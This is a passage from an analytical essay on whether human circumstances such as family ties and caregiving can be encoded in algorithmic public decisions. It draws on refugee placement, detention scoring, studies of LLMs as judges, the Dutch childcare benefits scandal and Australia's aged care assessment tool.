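Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose half the people in a survey would give a sister nearby a weight of 0.02 and the other half would give her 0.30. The average is 0.16, a weight that nobody in the survey would choose. Nowak (2026) tries to avoid this in *AllotNet*, which models how people think humanitarian agencies should share out scarce aid. The model learns eight sets of weights on seven ethical criteria and combines them differently depending on a person's background.

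Nobody knows the correct weights for real people, so Nowak tested the model on invented people. A program generated 5.6 million survey sessions for them, using moral views Nowak had fixed in advance, and the model had to recover those views from the answers alone. It passed all 16 tests and ranked the seven criteria in the right order, though Nowak says two of the tests were weaker than their titles suggest.

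This shows that the software can find a pattern of moral views if the pattern is there. The synthetic people belonged to hidden moral types, which is the structure the model looks for, and real people may not fall into such clear types. As of November 2026, Nowak hadn't trained the model on any real answers. The survey had collected 206 responses from 12 people, and he set them all aside as internal testing. The results also can't show which group's weights an agency should use.

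Nowak is keeping the seven criteria and their weights secret until August 2030, so that future participants don't learn how the survey scores their answers. That is reasonable for a study, but if an agency used the model before then, a mother who got no aid couldn't find out whether her children had counted in the decision. Under Nowak's rule, the system may put cases in a queue for human review but may never reject anyone itself. This protects applicants less if the money runs out before the reviewers reach the end of the queue.

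### Ties that count twice, or that people invent or lack

Weighting a family tie can count the same benefit twice, because relatives and compatriots help people find jobs. Bansak and colleagues cite earlier Swiss research in which refugees were about 0.3 percentage points more likely to be working after three years if their canton had a 10 percent larger community from their own country.

Suppose the mother's 0.48 chance of work in town B already includes 0.03 for her sister's help in finding a job. A survey then finds that people value having a sister nearby at 0.14, partly because of that same help. Adding the two figures gives town B 0.62, which appears to put it ahead of town A, but this counts the 0.03 twice. Counting it once gives town B 0.59, which is less than town A's score. The tie still deserves some weight, because a sister also provides company and can mind the children. Designers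 can avoid the double counting by telling survey participants that the chance of work already includes the sister's help, and asking them to value only the other benefits of having her nearby.

People may also lie about their ties if officials reward those ties. Canada temporarily removed its points for job offers in March 2025 because of fraud. It brought them back in November 2026 only for high-wage jobs, where IRCC had argued that a candidate's qualifications are easier to check. People will seldom find it worthwhile to invent a relative who only decides between otherwise equal cases, but they may if the relative guarantees them a place in a popular town. Officials can ask for documents, but a refugee who fled a war may have none to prove who her sister is, so strict checks would stop officials from counting the ties of some of the people who need it most.

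Like the points in ICE's tool, a weight on family can penalise people who have none, depending on what the system compares. If officials are choosing a town for one refugee who has no relatives anywhere, every town gets zero for relatives and the weight doesn't affect the choice. But Express Entry compares people with each other. An only child can never earn the sibling points, and each candidate who moves up because of a sibling can push somebody else below the cut-off. The same happens in refugee placement when two families want the last place in a town. An agency can limit this harm by counting other close relationships, such as a lifelong friendship, or by keeping some places for people who have neither relatives nor other close relationships.

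Refugees could also help set the weight. Swiss placement officers work from records without meeting them, and consider their preferences only in narrow exceptions. It seems odd to ask hundreds of strangers how much being near a sister matters and never ask the mother. She could say how much chance of work she would give up to be near her sister, or choose between the two towns after seeing her chances of work in each. Her answer can't settle everything, because others have a stake too, including taxpayers and the families who want the same places, but she and her children will live with most of the consequences.

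### Residents who would name no price

The weight given to family can be expressed in money. Bansak and colleagues estimated that each extra month a refugee works is worth 1,950 Swiss francs to the government in taxes, contributions and lower support payments. If the 12-point gap between the towns were a gap in the share of months worked over three years, it would equal 4.3 months of work, or about 8,400 francs. A government that chose town B would give up that much per adult to keep the sisters together. People disagree about whether this kind of calculation is useful or offensive.

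To choose a site for a third London airport, Britain's Roskill Commission compared four sites by putting a price on the good and bad effects of each. In December 1970 it recommended Cublington, in Buckinghamshire. Adams (1993) recalls in *The Emperor's Old Clothes* that the commission valued a Norman church at £50,000, the amount it was insured for against fire.

The commission also had to value people's attachment to their homes, so its researchers asked residents how much money would compensate them for having to leave the area. A significant share implied that no amount would. Adams quotes the economist David Pearce, who explained that the study cut off such answers at "some arbitrary level".

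The analysts could not leave any cost infinite, because one infinite cost makes the whole sum infinite and gives every resident a veto. But the cap they choose can decide the result. If nine households would each accept £5,000 and a tenth names no price, the total is £65,000 with a cap of £20,000 and £245,000 with a cap of £200,000. At the higher cap, the analyst's figure adds more to the total than the nine households' answers combined.

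Asking residents what they would pay to stay keeps their answers finite, since nobody can pay more than they have. Adams objects that this question assumes they have no right to stay. It also gives poor people's homes a low value. A refugee mother with no savings could pay almost nothing to live near her sister, but might not accept any sum to be sent away from her.

Defenders of pricing argue that choosing a site implies a value for the homes it destroys, even if nobody calculates one. Working out that value can at least expose inconsistency, for example if one placement office gives up 5 points of employment to keep sisters together and another gives up 30. *Cost‑Benefit Analysis in Transport*, an OECD working paper, notes that one critic called the airport study "nonsense on stilts" while others defended the method. The government rejected the commission's recommendation.

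People who refuse to name a price may be bargaining or protesting against the question. They may also mean that their home shouldn't be traded at all, and some philosophers argue that certain values can't be compared on one scale. If they mean this, their refusal is a constraint, and treating it as a very high price misrepresents it. But if residents at all four sites give the same answer, no site meets the constraint. The planners could then reverse the usual order and look first for the sites that would force the fewest people out against their will, using cost only to choose between sites that are about equal on that count.

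## Whether this kind of judgement can be encoded at all

To give a human factor a weight, a limit or a priority, designers have to write it down before the case arrives. There are four arguments, one of them more than two thousand years old, that nobody can write down everything a good official does, or that the government owes people more than written instructions can provide.

In an invented case, ICE has arrested a father whose wife does most of the childcare, so he truthfully tells the officer that he isn't primarily responsible for their children. But the form has no field for recording that their daughter is deaf and that he is the only other person at home who knows sign language.

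### No list is long enough

The oldest argument comes from Aristotle, in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argues that laws have to be written in general terms, but human affairs vary so much that in some matters no general statement is right for every case. A sensible lawmaker therefore writes down what holds for most cases, knowing that it will be wrong for some. In those cases, an official should decide as the lawmaker would have done if present. Aristotle calls this equity and compares it to the lead measuring rule used by some Greek masons, which bent to fit the shape of each stone.

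The father with the deaf daughter is probably such a case. But Aristotle says that the law is still correctly laid down, and asks only for somebody who can correct it in the exceptions. An agency can do this by keeping its rules and letting officials depart from them.

The best reply is that the agency can add questions to its list. After this case, it could add one about relatives who rely on the detainee to communicate, and the next such father would get credit for it. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* They studied 22,361 decisions by 21 bail magistrates in Harris County, Texas, about who could go home without paying cash bail. For each magistrate, they computed every small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) that fitted the decisions about as well as the best one. In about 18 percent of cases, none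 of a magistrate's trees gave the same answer as the magistrate.

The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and found an ordinary explanation every time. Somebody had made a mistake on the form, or the magistrate knew about a record from another county or had heard a detail that the database lacked. In two family assault cases with the same class of charge, for example, only one defendant got a personal bond because the other defendant's attack was worse.

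Many exceptions depend on facts that nobody had recorded, and a court could start recording some of these, such as how severe an assault was. Aristotle still has a point, because the first person in each new situation loses out, and every new item on the list needs exceptions of its own. For example, a rule that favours a father because he uses sign language with his daughter may need an exception if he also hits her.

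### Two towns that won't line up

Philosophers call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument.

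It applies to the refugee mother who could go to town A, with a 60 percent chance of work, or town B, with a 48 percent chance and her sister nearby. Suppose she has thought hard and finds neither town better. Raising the chance of work in A to 61 percent improves A, but she still wouldn't say that it now beats B. A system that gives each town a single total V can't reproduce her view:

If V(A) = V(B) and V(A⁺) > V(A), then V(A⁺) > V(B)

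A⁺ is the improved version of A. If having a relative nearby is given a weight of 0.12, B ties with A at 60 percent. If the weight is 0.13, B ties with A⁺ at 61 percent. No single weight makes B tie with both. The argument against encoding is therefore that some human factors are incommensurable with other goals, and an objective function turns everything into one number, so that number misrepresents the choice.

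Some philosophers deny the first premise. The mother may not know enough about how life would go in each town. John Broome thinks the problem is that "at least as good as" is vague and has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks people can still compare them through a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

Designers can challenge the second premise without settling this dispute. Suppose the agency accepts any weight between 0.08 and 0.16 for a relative nearby. Town B's total then ranges from 0.56 to 0.64. If Town A's total is 0.60 or 0.61, the program reports that the choice is unresolved, and if it is 0.70, A wins at every permitted weight. A range of scores is therefore compatible with the small improvement argument, which rules out a single score. This approach is close to an analysis by Wlodek Rabinowicz,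 in which two options are on a par if it is rational to prefer either.

Ranges create their own problem if staff may choose freely whenever the result is unresolved. Staff could move a family from A to B, and later from B to a third town with no relatives and a 57 percent chance of work. Each move is permitted, though nobody would send the family directly from A, where the chance is 60 percent, to the third town. To prevent this, the program has to keep a record of the options the family has already given up.

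Somebody also has to decide the unresolved cases. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that a coin flip is acceptable when people can't compare the options or don't know how they compare, but never when the options are on a par. She rejects a theory of rational choice on which any option will do if no other is better, which would let a program pick at random. She wants machines to recognise when options are on a par and bring in a human. More evidence wouldn't settle these cases, unlike those a model leaves undecided because the evidence is thin.

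It matters which human makes the commitment, because the mother can commit herself to a life near her sister and then work to make it a good one, whereas a placement officer can only commit her to it. Chang's proposal works less well for detention, where the public bears the harm of a missed hearing and a child bears part of the harm of detention.

Raz makes another argument, which using a range of weights can't answer. Most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that people can't have a companion unless they refuse to compare companionship with money. Some of the residents who named no price for their homes when the Roskill Commission asked may have felt something similar. But this argument is about how spouses and friends should think. An official who weighs the company of someone else's sister against that person's chance of work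 isn't betraying a sister, and has to choose a town for them anyway.

### Judging a person by other people

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines what he calls individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. A statistical model can only generalise. If it gives a father a 30 percent risk of missing his hearing, that figure describes how people with similar records behaved. Binns concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that law has drawn its credibility from carefully evaluating the individual, while predictive algorithms get their authority from patterns in a population.

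An obvious reply is that people generalise too. After Manchanda and colleagues excluded the unexplained cases, decision trees at most five questions deep reproduced at least 85 percent of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Age, earlier warrants and certain kinds of charge mattered most. Excluding the unexplained cases makes the trees look more accurate than they were, and a magistrate may look carefully at a defendant and still reach a predictable result. Binns's argument also requires only that people *can* judge someone individually. But if they seldom do so in a busy bail court, the father's right to a human judge gives him only a chance of individual attention.

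Binns himself raises two difficulties. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, which both require comparing people. And a system that sends only some cases to a person distributes individual justice unevenly, as ICE's caretaker flag did by sending some parents to a supervisor and leaving others to the formula.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has raised a related worry about the agency as a whole. She builds on Zacka's argument that an agency needs officials with different moral outlooks. One of Zacka's types is the indifferent official, who processes people without becoming involved with them. According to Schmitz and Bryson, Vredenburgh argued in 2023 that AI systems are most like this type. Schmitz and Bryson think "indifferent" may be too optimistic, since a system may be biased towards its supplier's interests. One reply to Vredenburgh is that a mix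 of outlooks does little for an applicant who happens to be assigned a strict official.

### Someone to hear and answer

Another argument concerns what the decision-maker owes the person, whatever the result. Before the government does someone serious harm, it should give them reasons and let them speak to somebody whose mind they could change. Somebody should also have to answer for the decision if it is wrong. The argument's last premise is that software can't do these things.

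The premise is most convincing about answering for decisions. Schmitz and Bryson explain that accountability works on officials because they care about their rank, their income and staying out of jail. A program has none of these to lose. But they argue that responsibility need not vanish when an agency uses AI. Where it does, in what they call an "ethics sink", they blame the people who designed the institution. An agency can meet the demand for someone to answer without having a person decide every case, by making a named official answerable for the system and giving staff the means to check it.

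In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interests in taking part and getting reasons, the state's duty to reason about individuals, and harm to others. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. Because people design the machine and choose its data, he thinks the dispute is about when a person gets involved, not whether one does.

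Two of his examples support opposite conclusions about relying on human judgement. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. She needed a person who could correct the result, but that person could step in after the automated check. In Flint, Michigan, the city gave up a highly effective tool for locating defective water pipes under pressure from residents. It went back to human decisions, which found far fewer of the pipes and left others in the ground.

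Huq would usually replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the ordinary statistical sense, a forecast is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the people it gives a 20 percent risk of missing their hearing go on to miss it. This right would protect people against bad forecasts, but it wouldn't protect the deaf girl, because the objective function leaves out the harm to her however good the forecast is. To cover her, the right would have to apply to the objective function as well as to the forecast.

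Huq's critique also has less force against the claim to a hearing. The father may not realise that his signing matters until someone asks what will happen at home while he is away. A fixed form covers only what its designers thought of, while a person can ask a follow-up question. A chatbot can too, so this part of the argument depends on whether a hearing is a way of collecting facts or something people deserve from one another, in which case better software doesn't help.

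### The luck of the draw

One argument for encoding this kind of judgement is that human decisions can vary with the official who makes them. Attorney General Robert Jackson told Congress in 1940 that it was repugnant for a judgment to depend on which judge happened to get the case. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), which quotes him, found that the results of American asylum cases depended largely on which official decided them. In Miami's immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of asylum before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. If the two judges received similar applicants, at least 83 in every 100 would have got a different answer from the other judge.

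*Refugee Roulette* also found that an applicant's chances were strongly affected by having a lawyer and by the judge's gender and earlier career. Pickens (2019), in *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience*, charts the study's figures. Female judges granted asylum in 54 percent of cases and male judges in 37 percent. Work for a non-governmental organisation was the only earlier experience associated with higher grant rates for both female and male judges.

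In 2017, the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies' *Recent TRAC Reports Reinforce the Conclusion that Asylum Decision-Making Remains Arbitrary* cited newer Syracuse University data showing that the differences persisted. Human Rights First's *USCIS Records Reveal Systemic Disparities in Asylum Decisions* found large gaps in fiscal year 2020 between the asylum offices, which decide some claims before they reach a court. New York's office granted asylum to 11 percent of Venezuelans, compared with 30 percent nationally. Houston's office refused all 14 Nicaraguans whose claims it decided, while offices nationally granted asylum to 44 percent. At the national rate, 14 refusals in a row would happen by chance about three times in 10,000, though Houston's applicants may have had weaker cases.

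Asylum decisions are mainly about the danger a person faces at home, so these figures show how much the outcome depends on the official, but not how officials treat family ties. The Harris County study covers decisions closer to detention. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Their models of two of the magistrates gave opposite answers for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or under.

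An encoded rule gives the same answer to the same facts, and people can read the trade-offs it makes. ICE's points for a citizen child had no good evidence behind them, but Evans and Koulish could find them in the released records and criticise them. By contrast, researchers needed thousands of decisions and a good deal of computing to learn what the Texas magistrates cared about. An encoded rule is also easier to correct. An agency that finds it has given children too little weight can fix every later case by changing one number. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, who didn't want to impose quotas on judges, had to recommend slower remedies such as better training and more independent appeals.

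These advantages work just as well for a bad rule. ICE's tool was perfectly consistent after 2017, when it recommended detention for everybody.

The case for encoding is strongest for facts that come up constantly, such as young children, caregiving and long residence. Officials see these facts in thousands of cases and evidently treat them inconsistently, so a stated weight or limit would help more people than it hurt. The case is weak for the father who uses sign language, because his situation may not come up again for years.

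### Programs that read the letters

Until recently, a system could use a fact only if somebody had created a field for it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can read a whole file, including a teacher's letter or an interview transcript. It could find the school's remark that only the father uses sign language at home. It could also have read the comments about separated families that ICE's system couldn't search. Aristotle's first premise now looks weaker, because an instruction to report anything relevant to the family doesn't have to mention sign language.

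Such a fact might not change a model's decision. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that 31 US federal judges had taken part in. Each participant decided an appeal in a war crimes case, which Posner and Saran say in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) they adapted from a real one at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

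Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy didn't. Law students had responded in the same way, while federal judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a judge, without success. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges disagreed and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

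The judges in the war crimes experiment were not obviously right. A defendant's likeability may be no reason to decide such an appeal differently, whereas the law gives officials discretion over a father's detention, and his daughter's needs could properly affect how they use it. Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) directly tested the conflict between rules and justice in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Prompting them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid.

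Newer models do better, at least in criminal cases. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 real cases from 18 countries and had lawyers write three judgments for each. One recorded what the court had decided, one applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one argued from the story without a proper legal basis. The researchers then gave models the evidence, statutes and comparable precedents for 128 of the cases, and checked which judgment each model's outcome came closest to:

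| Model | Closest to the court's decision | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model | 70 | 19 | 39 |

The commercial models made few errors, and those usually favoured the statute's standard result. GPT-5.6 made only eight errors, too few to be sure of its tendency, but all four models leaned the same way. The recordings of these cases were public, so some models may have been trained on them. The test also compares only outcomes and does not score the reasoning. In a separate experiment, Tu and colleagues built a system around the Qwen model and then replaced its recordings with written descriptions. Its average score fell from 81 to 57 percent, so an agency that gives a model only transcripts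 may lose a lot of what a judge would hear.

Other studies suggest ways a model could misjudge the father. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares 26 models with people on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers generally tracked people's, but they varied less and tended to be more favourable to the government, the father's opponent. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with different political views, and found that an emotional statement could hurt a defendant because the simulated jurors took it as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, found that five models were less swayed by prestige than people are, but more inclined to think well of someone for being a victim.

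Models may also respond to how well a case is argued. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), one model writes arguments for both parties and another picks the winner. A hearing is pointless if no argument can change the result, but if polished writing can change it, a father with a lawyer has an advantage over one without, as asylum seekers with lawyers already do.

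Decisions by a single model vary much less than decisions by different human judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares models with 123 retired judges on two invented cases of rape and violence, and the models' sentences differed from one another significantly less than the judges' did. Using the same model with the same instructions in every office would remove much of the luck that asylum seekers face.

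### Finding a fact and deciding what it is worth

These experiments mostly test two abilities together, finding a circumstance in a file and judging how much it should count. An agency could test the first separately by adding the school's letter to half of a set of otherwise identical files and counting how often the model reports that only the father signs. Nobody has correct answers for testing the second, because no record shows how much flight risk the government should accept so that a deaf girl can talk to her father. Tu and colleagues treat the courts' own decisions as correct, so if those courts ignored families, a model that does the same would get a perfect score.

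Sensible answers alone wouldn't give a model the authority to decide. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people judge power by whether someone has the right to exercise it, under rules they recognise, with reasons they can follow and a real chance to challenge the result. Abiri doesn't insist on a human behind every decision. Where an agency can't explain each result in detail, he suggests publishing the principles the system follows, sending short letters with plain reasons when the consequences are serious, and letting people have their case looked at again.

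Even when a model appears to decide how much a circumstance matters, a person sets its value. Katz and Zamir's models switched between law and justice according to their instructions, so whoever writes the instructions largely decides how circumstances are weighed. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* concludes from research on breach of contract that choosing a language model is itself an exercise of legal judgement. A procurement officer who changes suppliers could alter how much children count in thousands of detention cases without ever knowing it. The model's explanations might not reveal the change because, as Posner pointed out in his lecture, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. He would leave close calls to people, saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

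An agency could use the model to extract facts from the file and have an official with the legal authority to weigh them make the decision. The model would list the fact that only the father uses sign language at home, citing the page of the school's letter, and the official would decide whether this justifies releasing him. The two jobs still overlap, because a model that picks ten facts out of a 400-page file has in effect given the rest no weight. The agency can reduce this problem by instructing the model to list every effect on the family, however small, and by showing the list to the father before anyone decides, since he would notice straight away if it left out the sign language.

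## Systems whose results officials could not change

An official may read in a file that only the father can use sign language with his deaf daughter, but the official can act on this only with the power to change the system's result. In the Netherlands and Australia, officials passed along results they could see were wrong for the person concerned, because they could not change them or believed they could not.

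### A missing receipt and a full repayment

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for working parents, and most of it for parents on low incomes. The benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, pays in advance and works out later how much the parent was entitled to. For years, if parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the office decided they were entitled to nothing and demanded the entire benefit back.

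Take an invented mother whose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The government advances €10,000 and she owes the other €2,000, but her receipts show that the childcare agency received only €11,500 in total. If her benefit shrank in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would be entitled to

€10,000 × 11,500 / 12,000 = €9,583

and would have to repay €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule she had to repay €10,000. Families with several children, or several years of missing paperwork, ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The office also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refused them an ordinary payment plan.

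The all-or-nothing rule came partly from how the office interpreted the statute, which said that a parent owed the full amount of a recovery. The office took this to mean that it couldn't reduce the debt, however small the shortfall. The law had no hardship clause for such cases. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that officials had raised concerns within the government about the rule's harshness long before anyone changed it.

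### What the risk model added

The office couldn't check every claim, so from 2013 it used a statistical model to choose which ones to check. The model learned from past claims that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, gave new claims a risk score, and sent those with the highest scores to an official. Until 2018, one of its predictors was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled this discriminatory. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who checked a claim got no explanation of its high score.

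The model influenced who had to produce receipts, and the repayment rule determined what happened to someone with one missing. A parent's expected loss is the product of three numbers:

expected loss = chance of a check × chance that the check finds a shortfall × amount to repay

Suppose one check in ten finds a shortfall like the mother's, and the office checks foreign parents twice as often as Dutch parents:

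| Repayment rule | Expected loss if the office checks 1 parent in 100 | Expected loss if it checks 2 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | €10.00 | €20.00 |
| In proportion to the shortfall | €0.42 | €0.83 |

With these numbers, removing the discrimination from the model would halve foreign parents' losses, while changing the repayment rule would cut everyone's losses by 96 percent. The discrimination would still have been wrong under a mild rule, since foreign parents would have faced more suspicion and demands for paperwork, but it wouldn't have bankrupted anyone over €500.

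Some of the harm came from officials' decisions rather than from the model or the rule. A team investigating fraud by childminding agencies sometimes stopped payments to all of an agency's customers at once. The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the office in 2017 over one such case, which affected 232 families. In March that year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the office, had written in a memo that the office had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. No algorithm prevented her superiors from following this advice, but they didn't follow it.

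### The judges change their minds

Parents who went to court usually lost. The highest court for benefit disputes, a division of the Council of State, had accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the statute for years. It abandoned that reading in October 2019, although the relevant wording had not changed. It decided that the office could calculate a benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and that it had to weigh the consequences for the parent before recovering money.

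On the later reading, the officials had more room than they thought, but an official who reduced a debt in 2015 would have been contradicting the country's highest administrative judges. In 2021 the division published a study of its own role, in which it concluded that it had kept to the strict line for too long, and its chairman apologised. Parliament had added a hardship clause in 2020. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

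### Children placed in care

Statistics Netherlands found that 1,675 children of affected parents lived in care at some point between 2015 and 2021. Later counts passed 2,000, partly because the government kept recognising more victims. These figures are for children, so the number of families is lower.

Statistics Netherlands found no evidence that the scandal had made child protection orders more likely, though many people had concluded that the benefits office caused these parents to lose their children. A debt of €40,000 could do that through eviction, depression or divorce. To test this, the agency compared affected families with families in similar circumstances who weren't known victims. Affected families had come into contact with child protection more often than the average Dutch family, but not more often than the similar families.

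That is a real reason to doubt that the scandal caused most of the removals. It doesn't rule out that the scandal caused some, because an average is weak evidence about any particular family. The comparison also depends on how well official records capture a family's circumstances. Some of the comparison families may have been victims the government hadn't yet recognised, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were. If the office's demands had already made a family poor when the statisticians matched it with another poor family, the comparison would miss part of the harm.

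### From an assessor's answers to a funding level

The law gives officials less discretion in the Australian case. The federal Support at Home programme pays for care and equipment so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. It has eight levels of funding, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

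An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. It includes 11 clinically validated tests of abilities such as memory and mobility, and the assessor uses the ones that apply. An algorithm then turns the answers into a result, and an official known as an assessment delegate issues the formal decision. The person may be ineligible, qualify for a more basic programme, or get one of the eight levels. A separate algorithm determines how urgent the case is.

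*FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, describes three layers in the funding calculation: what the person can do, how well their needs are currently being met, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than that of someone with the same abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules, which are regulations, spell out the first two. The compounding factors enter through regression equations (formulas with weights estimated from data), which the Rules don't contain.

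Ideally, the designers would have estimated these weights by following people after their assessments and recording what care they received and how they fared. According to the Hindustan Times article, there is no public evidence that they did. Instead, experts scored how much support a person with given answers would need. Since expert opinion is the system's standard for a correct result, it is a little strange that the expert who visits the person at home can't correct the result.

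Asking how well someone's needs are met also brings their family's help into the calculation. Suppose a woman lifts, washes and feeds her husband every day. If the assessor records that his needs are well met, he may get less funding than a man with the same illness who lives alone. That is a sensible way to share limited money while she can manage, but a score based on the help he gets today could easily miss that she is 84 and hurt her back last month.

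### How the override disappeared

The department tested the questionnaire on 22,002 people in 2023. It hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to judge whether the data were good enough to build a funding system on. Taylor Fry wrote that it was prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect anyone's funding. It treated the fact that a person might still make the final decision as an important limit on its opinion, and didn't examine whether the system would be good enough without that person.

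Liao recounts in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance promised assessors they could override the result. In mid-October 2025, officials were emailing each other about who had the authority to do so. On 31 October, the day before Support at Home started, the department issued a new version of the assessment manual, which allowed overrides only for short-term care, such as end-of-life care, and for nursing home places. Assessors could no longer move someone from level 3 to level 4.

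The department told assessment organisations that, on clear legal advice, it had "clarified" when assessors could override the algorithm. Section 81-10 of the Rules set the criteria for each level and, on the department's reading, didn't permit any other result. The usual rule that officials may not surrender their discretion therefore offers little help, because the Rules gave them no discretion. The software still had an override button with a prompt for a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and speak to organisations whose assessors pressed it outside the permitted cases.

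Staff had prepared answers to likely questions. One question was whether the calculation would take account of hardship or other extenuating circumstances. In their answer, staff listed the three layers and promised the same funding to people with similar characteristics and needs, but did not mention hardship. Another question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. Staff answered that assessors could not, but recommended culturally appropriate tests.

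### The cases that critics say it misses

Assessors, families and advocates have complained most about the tool's results for people who are getting worse quickly and people whose difficulties don't look physical. Liao reports that the results repeatedly failed to reflect the urgency of motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to move, speak and swallow within a few years. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority route for people with that disease, but people with other illnesses that progress just as fast still have to rely on the algorithm.

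HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, describes cases in which a person's priority rating didn't reflect their dementia or complex needs. The 2023 trial may partly explain this. Taylor Fry found that assessors hardly used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. The designers would therefore have had less data on dementia than they had planned for, though this doesn't prove that the finished algorithm underrates it.

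A low funding level is a separate problem from a long wait, and the algorithms don't explain all of the waiting. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, while over 390,000 had ongoing packages. SBS News reported that John Wilson's family spent A$2,000 on a ramp and a fall monitor while he waited, and that his funding came three weeks after he died. A better priority score might have moved him ahead in the queue, but someone else would then have waited longer.

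### Complaints and reviews

People who disagree with their funding level have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of the previous financial year under the old system. By then the department had finished 606 of the 989. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 unaccounted for.

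Of the reviewed decisions that the department either upheld or changed, it changed 59 percent. That figure covers only 224 people, who had reason to think something had gone wrong, so they may not be typical of everyone assessed. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review. But old people who are ill are among the least likely to write to a government department within 28 days, so the small number of requests is weak evidence that everyone else got the right level.

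A successful review may also show less about the algorithm than it seems to. If the Rules prescribe the level, a reviewer can correct a wrong answer on the form but presumably has no more power than the assessor to help the people an override was for, those whose answers were all accurate but whose level is still too low.

In July 2026 the government announced that clinical delegates would be able to refer a complex case to the department when the result didn't reflect the person's needs, according to CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026). It had not yet given details. As Liao describes it, assessors could change what went into the system, but the algorithm's funding result would still be final. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the plan sensible but asked how people could appeal and what would happen when someone's condition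 changed after the assessment.

### What the Ombudsman found

On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report finding that the department had run the assessment system unreasonably. Orange City Life quotes his finding that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" important parts of the law it had set up.

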